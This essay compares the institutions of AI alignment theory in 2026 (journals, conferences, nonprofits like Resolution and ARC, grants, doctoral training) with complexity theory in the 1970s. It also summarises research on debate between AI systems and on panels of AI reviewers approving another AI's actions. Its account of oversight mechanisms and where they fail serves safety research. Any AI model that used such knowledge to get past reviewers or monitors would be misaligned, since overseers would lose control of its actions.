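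Suppose the judge wants to know the total of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one of them. The two debaters state different totals. Each must then give totals for the two halves of the list that add up to its overall total. Since the overall totals differ, the debaters must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about, and they divide it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up. A debater who told the truth throughout always wins. The judge resembles the checking procedure in the definition of NP, which can verify an answer without being able to find it.

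Disputes about a computer program or a research plan rarely divide so neatly. The argument also depends on both debaters playing well, and training may not produce such debaters. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research that started in 2026, warn that debate is useless if training never reaches honest play, even if honest play is the best strategy in theory. They want to prove that methods like debate become safe enough given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so the founders expect to rely on assumptions about the training process.

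Another question is whether anyone can predict what a neural network will do from how it works, without running it. Answering this is the main project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano returned to lead in 2026. Testing a network by running it often misses rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. An explanation of how the network produces its answers might reveal the failure.

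Christiano observes that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation, and he thinks it very likely that neural networks have explanations too. But he puts the chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

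Researchers in agent foundations ask more basic questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal and when a system that can rewrite itself will keep its original goals. Much of this work is closer to philosophy and decision theory than to machine learning.

### How many people work on it

Arb Research estimated how many full-time researchers worked on each line of alignment research in 2025, including eight kinds of theory. It estimated that three people worked on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and between five and ten on guarantees like the ones Resolution wants for debate. Its estimate for each of the other six, including ARC's, was between one and ten. The total for all eight is between 14 and 73 people.

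The total is rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, gave no number for agent foundations, and may have counted some people twice. It also depends on what counts as alignment theory. The survey lists Timaeus, a group that used a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop, under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Adding Timaeus's line of work, at 10 to 50 people, would raise the total to between 24 and 123. Even 123 is small beside the more than 500 people who, Arb Research estimates, try to improve models' behaviour by adjusting their training.

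The field has grown since then, though some of the growth comes from people changing employers. Resolution brought together Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the theorists among them were already in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August 2026 that Resolution was approaching 30 staff, and its founders want the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. Some of these will be engineers and administrators.

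### Meetings and journals

Alignment theorists had their own website before they had a conference. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which started around 2015. Researchers post technical work there and comment on each other's posts. This is faster than publishing at a conference, but comments are less useful than referee reports to a hiring committee that can't judge the work itself.

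The main meeting is ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment held every year since 2024. In *Announcing*, ILIAD's notice for its five-day meeting in Berkeley in August 2026, the organisers expected 150 to 200 people, not far short of the 225 who registered for IBM's 1972 symposium. Tickets were free, and people who needed help with travel could apply for it. Participants propose and lead the sessions, so newcomers can easily present half-finished ideas, but outsiders can infer little about the quality of the work from its place on the programme. STOC's committee, by contrast, rejected more than half of the papers it received in the 1970s.

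ILIAD also seems to serve an existing network, as STOC did at first. ILIAD's list of people confirmed for 2025 included Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Jacob Hilton of ARC.

Refereed venues are newer. The proceedings of AAAI (2026), a general artificial intelligence conference held in Singapore in January, include a special track on AI alignment, which theorists share with experimenters. The Alignment Journal is closer to what theoretical computer scientists had in the 1970s. Its papers are a permanent version of record, and its editors accept refutations of published results and attempts at a mathematical formulation that failed for a clear reason. Its plans, set out in *An Alignment Journal*, include paying reviewers. The journal started by invitation only, with open submissions planned for October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether theorists will send it their best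 work. It has announced funding for only its first year, mostly from a single philanthropic fund.

Alignment theorists can also use older institutions. Resolution's founders point out that research like ARC's keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, which specialists outside alignment might be able to settle. A complexity theorist who proved one could submit the proof to FOCS or STOC.

FOCS and STOC let theoretical computer scientists respond to a result within about six months. Resolution's founders think this pace is too slow for alignment, because superintelligence might arrive within a few years and leave time for only a handful of exchanges. This was one of their reasons for putting several research groups in one organisation.

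### What AI companies pay for

AI companies employ some alignment theorists, much as General Electric and IBM employed complexity theorists. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, works on OpenAI's safety team and is still a professor of mathematics at Toronto. Benjamin Van Roy, who studies mathematical models of misalignment, leads a team at Google DeepMind and is a professor at Stanford. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked with Geoffrey Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, to design a new form of debate.

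Resolution's founders argue that safety research at AI companies has settled on too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They have an interest in this view, since they compete with those companies for staff and chose to remain independent. But Arb Research's list of OpenAI's safety work in 2025 fits their view, as it consists mainly of experiments, training methods and policy documents. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, spoke at the workshop about how theorists could make their work more useful to empirical researchers. Hartmanis and Stearns were under less pressure of this kind at General Electric.

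Companies also pay for research elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI launched in 2025. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

### The comparison

| Condition | Theoretical computer science in the 1970s | Alignment theory in 2026 | Does alignment theory have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular refereed meeting | FOCS and STOC, each held every year | A yearly conference with sessions led by participants, and a track at a general AI conference | Partly |
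| Journals or archival proceedings | Proceedings of both conferences, and several journals | One new specialist journal, and the proceedings of general AI conferences | Just beginning |
| Permanent university posts | Posts for theorists in new departments | A few professors in established subjects; many of the main groups are in nonprofits | Mostly not |
| Recognised doctoral route | Doctorates under theorists, in computer science, mathematics or engineering | Doctorates in other subjects under a few interested professors, and short fellowships | Mostly not |
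| Patient funder of small individual grants | The NSF theory programme | One round of 60 British grants for all kinds of alignment research, and short grants from philanthropists | Small grants, but not patient ones |
| Industrial laboratories that pay for theory | IBM, General Electric and Bell Laboratories | AI companies employ some theorists and contribute to outside grants, but favour experiments | Partly |
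| Teaching demand | Rapid growth in computer science students | Little sign of demand for teachers of alignment theory | No |

Alignment theory most lacks secure posts, doctoral training and dependable small grants. The lack of demand for teaching makes secure posts harder to create.

### Secure posts

A theorist with a permanent university post in the 1970s could lose a grant and keep working. Many alignment theorists work for nonprofits whose donors or managers can end a whole line of research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long worked on agent foundations, did this in 2024 when it moved from technical research to public communication and policy (MIRI 2024). Its leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding, but according to MIRI's June newsletter, they decided to part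 ways with the team.

In a comment on the newsletter, someone from MIRI wrote that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the commenter still thought the work was worth having. Another commenter, who was trying to find the team a new home, described setting up an organisation called AFFINE for several former members. AFFINE received little money, and the researchers still seemed likely to have to apply for funding individually.

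When Berkeley refused Cook tenure, he had offers from several computer science departments. MIRI's former researchers had few potential employers, and there was no network of university departments to hire them to continue their work. Resolution and ARC have since started hiring, which improves the prospects of theorists whose work fits their plans. Resolution lists agent foundations among its research interests.

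Some alignment theorists do hold university posts. The journal's senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Andrew Saxe, a professor of theoretical neuroscience and machine learning at University College London. Vincent Conitzer, one of the journal's advisers, is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. All three have the security that theorists had in the 1970s, but their universities could hire them without valuing alignment theory as a separate subject.

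Hartmanis and Karp left companies for universities, but Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics at Melbourne to work on alignment at Timaeus, and then helped found Resolution. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, so an academic who makes the same move may gain income and colleagues but lose tenure.

Research nonprofits have no undergraduates, so unlike the departments of the 1970s, they cannot pay theorists out of teaching income. A university could hire an alignment theorist to teach machine learning or statistics, much as Cook taught first-year programming at Toronto. That post would continue even if donors' interests changed. But many people outside alignment can teach those courses, so more students would not necessarily lead universities to hire more alignment theorists.

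### Doctoral students

Like Hartmanis at General Electric, many leading alignment theorists have no doctoral students of their own, because they work at ARC or Resolution, which do not award doctorates.

A student can still write a thesis on alignment theory, for example with Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT, or Conitzer, who leads a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon. The field has no degree of its own, but that may not be a problem, since Harvard trained both Cook and Meyer before it had a computer science department. It matters more that only a few professors can supervise such a thesis. If one of them moves to a company or changes subject, their university may have nobody to replace them.

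Short programmes are another way into the field. Iliad, which organised the conference, ran an intensive course in London in April 2026. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later announced three more cohorts of its fellowship, all due to start before the end of the year, arguing that new people should join the field as soon as possible because there may be little time left. Such a course can teach an able mathematician the open questions, but a doctoral student also has several years to fail at one problem and try another, and an adviser whose recommendation other universities understand.

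Resolution, alignment theory's largest and fastest-growing employer, will do little to fill this gap directly. Its founders plan to hire experienced researchers but not people who still need substantial mentoring. They acknowledge that this could leave beginners with fewer opportunities, because the senior people they recruit might otherwise have founded groups and trained newcomers elsewhere. They say that healthy sciences have depended on contact between generations, and have asked for ideas about creating posts like postdoctoral fellowships for younger researchers with their own plans.

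### Small grants that continue

Alignment theory has enough money by the standards of the 1970s. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Adjusted for inflation, the base grant alone is worth roughly eight years of the NSF's theory budget at its 1973 level.

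The NSF's grants, however, only supplemented university salaries. Resolution has to pay for full salaries, offices and computing, and it does experiments and automated research as well as theory. If it had 60 staff and spent $500,000 a year on each, including computing, $108 million would last about 3.6 years.

The money also came from a single decision by one funder. Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder for now, confirmed the grant just six weeks after their first conversation. American theorists in the late 1970s depended almost as heavily on the NSF, but it decided on each proposal separately, so a bad decision affected one project and a rejected theorist could apply again. If Coefficient Giving lost confidence in Resolution, several lines of theory could lose most of their money at once. Resolution plans to use a small part of the grant to support research elsewhere, which would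 spread the risk a little.

The Alignment Project came closest to the NSF's way of working. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and chose 60, so at most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded. The awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled about £27 million, averaging roughly £450,000.

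The programme wanted to attract theorists, among others, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers subjects including computational complexity, information theory, cryptography and game theory. The programme's advisory board included Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner known for her work in cryptography and complexity. One grant went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour and will apply their methods to AI systems. Other grants paid for experiments or building new systems, and UK AISI did not publish a separate total for theory.

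Bergemann and Morris are in much the same position as NSF-funded theorists were in the 1970s. They have university chairs, and the grant lets them spend time on a new question. When the grant ends they will still have jobs, but they may go back to economics unless another grant follows.

The next round of Alignment Project grants may be a long way off. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Some of the team that ran the project left to start Resolution, which may have contributed to the change.

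Private donors have sometimes been more persistent. *When you donate can matter more than where*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the funding of Timaeus. The group began in August 2023 with $143,000 for a project planned for six months, and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that year. Coefficient Giving followed in 2025 with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. Repeated small grants thus kept a new theoretical programme going until a larger funder began supporting it. But the post uses Timaeus as an example of a successful early donation, so it does not show how often other groups ran out of money before they found a larger funder.

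Kosoy's work is funded for a shorter period. She directs AI research at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, which reported at the end of 2025 that its basic work was fully funded through most of 2026 and that it was looking for more funding (ALTER 2025). Arb Research lists four funders for her agenda, including UK AISI and Coefficient Giving, so she does not depend on a single donor. But a mathematician deciding whether to join her on a problem that might take five years could not count on more than one year's salary.

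The NSF is not among the four, though it has taken some interest in the wider subject. Arb Research's survey includes the report of an NSF workshop on the science of safe AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, backs the Alignment Project and also supports work on using AI to explain other AI systems. Most of that work is closer to engineering than to theory. Neither funder offers alignment theorists what the NSF offered complexity theorists, a programme that an individual could apply to with a few pages of mathematics and expect to still exist the following year.

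## Would better institutions make alignment theory grow?

A funder could pay for the secure posts, doctoral places and dependable small grants that alignment theory lacks. People who work on alignment disagree about how much that would help. Some want to build venues and posts now. Others think the field must first agree on a problem, that universities move too slowly, or that AI systems will soon do most of the proving. The early history of complexity theory supports part of each argument.

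### Building before the breakthrough

MacKinlay and Riedel, founders of the Alignment Journal, argue in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* that some theoretical work needs a new venue, partly because no existing one has the right reviewers. *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies*, which sets out the journal's plans, says that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research, while machine learning conferences reward short-term performance gains over understanding. It also says that workshop papers do little for an academic career, and that on online forums only the most popular posts attract close expert scrutiny.

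Alignment theory also has some funding and teaching at universities. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson announced a large grant from Open Philanthropy for a group of students and postdoctoral researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. He wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" to which alignment researchers could bring problems in theoretical computer science. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, teaches a graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, that covers debate between AI systems and a mathematical model of whether a machine will let people switch it off.

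The symposium that became FOCS is the precedent for building institutions early. Its organisers did not know in 1960 that complexity would become its main subject, but when Cook presented his theorem more than ten years later, enough theorists held posts to start extending it within months.

However, historians remember this symposium because the field succeeded. A fair test would also count the meetings founded around 1960 for subjects that never had a breakthrough like Cook's. The engineers who came to the early symposia wanted cheaper circuits, so they had a reason to attend that did not depend on any future breakthrough. Most of the growth in posts came from demand for teachers, which a journal cannot create.

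The people who built the Alignment Forum considered a conference or a journal and decided against both. Pablo (2022), in an online encyclopaedia entry, quotes them as saying that two decades earlier they might have invested in one, but that an online forum allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review. The new journal's founders evidently think the forum did not do enough. But formal review has critics too. A commenter on an earlier proposal, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, had published a few physics papers and recalled that the only useful remark from a referee was about a typo.

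The Alignment Journal offers to pay reviewers more for better, faster reviews. Under one possible schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review, delivered two weeks early by the reviewer who also writes the public summary, would earn $1,500. The journal is now open to all authors, and its front page recently listed four papers under review. The editors wanted nine reviewers for them and had found three. This is one moment in the life of a very new journal, but it suggests that qualified reviewers of alignment theory are hard to find even when they are offered pay.

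### An agreed problem

MacKinlay and Riedel admit that a badly run journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". The danger is greatest when researchers in a field do not agree on what they are trying to prove. Hiring committees and referees reward work they can judge, so new institutions might favour tidy theorems over messier work on more important questions.

Alignment theorists don't agree on their basic concepts. In his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer, the Carnegie Mellon professor who advises the journal, asked whether researchers are thinking about alignment in the right way, and whether "agent" is a good abstraction for an AI system and, if so, what the term means. Complexity theorists argued about the best machine model in the 1960s, but P contained the same problems under all of them. Alignment theorists have no similar result showing that their choice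 of definition makes little difference.

One exchange about the journal shows how the pressure towards publishable work could arise. A commenter on the announcement argued that most key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that was still unclear to its author. Someone replied on the journal's behalf that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new technical journal, but that there was no point in starting one that excluded the work that matters. The founders know about the problem, but they need a reputation first, and theorems are the safest way to get one.

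Complexity theorists had no agreed problem for most of the 1960s, but their conferences still published the hierarchy theorems and, eventually, Cook's paper. They also published a great deal of work on automata, a subject American theorists had largely abandoned by the mid-1970s. Nobody outside the field suffered from this. If alignment theorists spent ten years on definitions that turned out not to fit real AI systems, the consequences could be far worse.

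Several current programmes produce results that a newcomer could check and extend. One paper under review at the journal studies when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions even though none of them shares the goals of the system's owner. Suppose a company values speed and safety equally, and compares each proposed action with a default plan. One reviewer cares only about speed and another only about safety. An action that raises speed by 3 and lowers safety by 5 would leave the company worse off by 2. The speed reviewer approves it and the safety reviewer objects. If the company requires both to approve, no accepted action can lower either score, so the company never ends up worse off than under the default plan.

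If the company accepted actions despite one objection, the harmful one would get through. With two reviewers of each kind, it could safely ignore a single objection, because any action that lowered safety would draw two objections. The paper proves that, in general, ignoring k objections is safe exactly when, after any k reviewers are removed, the owner's goals are still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' goals, with no negative weights, plus a term that no possible proposal makes negative.

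Another submission removes two assumptions from an earlier theorem that any sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its surroundings. The agent may now act partly at random and see only part of its surroundings. A student could enter the field similarly, by trying to prove an existing theorem with one fewer assumption. But in the 1970s, schedulers and circuit designers learned from reductions about problems they already had, while an AI company may learn nothing about its models from a theorem with fewer assumptions.

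Christiano's No-Coincidence Principle comes closer to a central problem. Stony Brook University's *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, the notice for a lecture by Aaronson, lists it among the areas where theorists could help. The informal idea is that a very surprising property of a computation must have an explanation. ARC turned this into a conjecture about circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. A random circuit sends each of them to an output that also ends in n zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ inputs should do this, or about a million when n is 20. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a circuit had no such inputs.

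ARC conjectured that a single fast procedure could check explanations for all such circuits. Every circuit with the surprising property would have a reasonably short explanation that passes, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no explanation would pass. This resembles the definition of NP, with explanations in place of certificates, except that the checker may occasionally accept an explanation for a circuit without the property. A complexity theorist can work on the conjecture without knowing anything about alignment. Its relevance to alignment depends on whether neural networks resemble these circuits closely enough, and on whether people can find the explanations as well as check them.

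The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit led by cryptographers and other researchers who plan to define safety properties for AI precisely and invent mechanisms that guarantee them, as they did for security. They see the lack of an agreed problem as a reason to found an institute, and they don't expect to settle the definitions first. In cryptography, they say, a new protocol could reveal the right concept, and a proof that something was impossible could show that the problem needed restating.

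Resolution's founders start from a practical question instead. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports that they want principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in training to also behave well on long tasks in the world. According to *Geoffrey Irving on How to Solve Alignment*, a theorem can be useful without proving a system safe. It might show that one family of training methods overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't, so that companies know which to abandon. Theorists can then judge a result's relevance by asking whether it would change what a company does.

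These programmes partly meet the objection because they give newcomers precise statements to prove. But none has an equivalent of Cook's theorem, which made progress on one problem count as progress on all the others, and better rules for review panels do not help anyone explain a neural network.

### How long institutions take

Many people in AI expect alignment theory to have far less time than complexity theory had. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Two forecasters estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's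 median date for full automation was 2040.

The first switching-circuit symposium took place in October 1960, almost eleven and a half years before Karp's talk at IBM in March 1972. The same length of time starting in December 2026 would end in the spring of 2038. Erdil's median forecast would leave just enough time for that, but Kokotajlo's forecast probably would not.

Some institutions produce results much faster than others, however. Doctoral training was the slow part in the 1970s. People who finished in 1980 had typically taken six years, and at that pace a student who started in autumn 2027 would finish in 2033. Meetings and publications were quicker. STOC was two years old when it published Cook's theorem, and the Alignment Journal's founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 could therefore support a journal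 or a conference, but would have little reason to fund a new doctoral programme.

Resolution is an attempt to avoid the slow parts. Its founders put several lines of research in one organisation because they think science moves fastest when very talented researchers interact closely. This has precedents in complexity theory, where Hartmanis and Stearns worked together at General Electric, and Cook and Borodin worked across a hall from each other in Toronto. But those were pairs whose ideas spread through universities and conferences that others had built. A single organisation could produce an important idea quickly, but there might still be too few people elsewhere to take it up.

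Short forecasts also leave room for slow projects. If Erdil is right, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the field will still have work to do in 2029, and even Kokotajlo does not rule it out. Christiano's estimate of one in three is based on the assumption that nobody slows down. Governments or companies might, and students who started in the meantime would then be useful. A funder who doesn't know which forecast is right could reasonably pay for both slow and fast projects.

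### When AI systems prove the theorems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics and related fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in complexity theory. The conjecture concerns networks whose points each receive one of k colours. Every link has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links to work out the others, and trying another colour if that fails.

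This method fails when a few rules have to be broken. The conjecture, now a theorem, says that for any small fraction ε there is some number of colours for which it is NP-hard to tell whether some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules or no colouring satisfies more than ε of them. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation for a whole range of optimisation problems. So the proof answers a version of the question that Johnson, Sahni and Gonzalez were asking in the early 1970s.

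The same release included a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, and a new method for multiplying matrices. Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that either the randomness result or the unique games proof could have been the result of the year in all of theoretical computer science. Later that month, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that implies satisfiability takes exponential time. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that many claims about the difficulty of other problems rely on the conjecture.

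Aaronson concluded that everyone in his field who cared about solving crisply stated problems was now in the same position. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the AI's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without another AI's help. But she could also imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

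If alignment theory developed in the same way, funders would need fewer people to prove theorems and more to choose problems and judge the answers. Resolution plans to seek larger sums once it has shown that it can partly automate alignment theory and experiments. According to Patel's summary of his interview, Christiano thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. The hope, according to the same summary, is that AI systems will find the solution as they rapidly improve.

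Proving has also become cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The system solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, wholly or in part. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with the failures included. The Alignment Journal's founders put the cost of a typical American research paper at $50,000 to $200,000, and consider about $3,000 reasonable for reviewing one. On these figures, reviewing a result could cost as much as producing it.

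Some of the judging is also automatic. About 42 per cent of the results came with complete proofs that a computer had checked in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs or their companions within days and repaired fourteen more. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original question. In alignment, choosing that statement is often the main difficulty. A correct proof that a system is "safe" would be worthless if the definition of safety left out something important.

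The history of NP-completeness supports the idea that good problems are scarcer than proofs. After Cook defined NP-completeness and Karp showed how widely it applied, hundreds of reductions followed in about six years, many of them short. An AI system of the kind OpenAI used could probably have found most of them in days, but only after someone had posed the problem. The mathematician David Bessis describes the same imbalance in his own career. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he writes that solving a well-known conjecture permanently raised his standing, although he thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions he relied on. Committees that reward theorems would also have to reward definitions.

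But AI systems may improve at choosing problems too. Owen Cotton-Barratt expects this to take longer than automating experiments. He argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) that conceptual research has no verifiable signal of what counts as progress, so developers have little to train on. All of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had precise statements before the system received them. Cotton-Barratt thinks the alignment problem would be close to solved if developers did automate conceptual work well, and the shortage of human theorists would then hardly matter.

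Until then, the field needs people with good judgement, and theorists have usually developed it by proving things. Johnson began with a reduction so easy that it embarrassed him and later co-wrote the standard guide to the subject. Henry Yuen, a complexity theorist, spent a couple of years in graduate school on a problem that OpenAI's system has since solved. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he instinctively felt the importance of the problems in that batch of results. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, points out that proving important theorems and training the next generation used to go together, and that mathematicians will now have to separate them.

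That gives universities and conferences a new purpose. Seth Lazar, a philosopher on the Alignment Journal's senior editorial board, is starting an annual conference on the philosophy of AI and computing. He told Weinberg (2026), in *New*, that meeting in person matters more when AI systems can write a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt. He thinks philosophical progress involves more than accumulating true claims. Aaronson had just announced a course on alignment theory when OpenAI released its results.

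Automation carries a further risk in alignment that complexity theorists did not face, because faster research could also bring forward the danger the field is working on. Agent foundations researchers who joined Resolution explained in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they did not endorse all of its other work. They expect Resolution to avoid automation research that could make AI systems more capable in general, since that might leave people less time to solve the alignment problem.

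### What history can settle

Historians could use the archives of STOC and the NSF to narrow the disagreements about what happened in the 1970s, but not to resolve those about alignment or the future of AI.

| View | Disagreement about history | Disagreement about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Build venues and posts now | Whether theorists could have taken up NP-completeness as quickly without the posts and meetings of the 1960s | Whether good alignment theorists are short of posts and venues, or of promising ideas |
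| Find an agreed problem first | Whether early committees favoured work because it was easy to judge | Whether any precise problem captures what people need from AI systems |
| Universities are too slow | How long each kind of institution took to affect research | How soon superintelligence will arrive, and whether anyone will delay it |
| AI systems will do the theory | Whether Cook's definition was scarcer than the proofs that followed | Whether AI systems can choose the right problems and people can check their choices |

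The most pessimistic view is almost entirely about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, debated Irving at the ILIAD conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he suspected that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. A commenter on the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* wrote that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to a solution.

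Complexity theory can't provide a counterexample, because P versus NP is still open after more than fifty years of conferences, academic posts and grants. The field grew anyway because it produced many other results worth having. Alignment theory could be useful in the same way if Irving is right that partial results can steer companies away from dangerous methods. If Yudkowsky is right, it could grow just as fast and still fail to show how to align AI.
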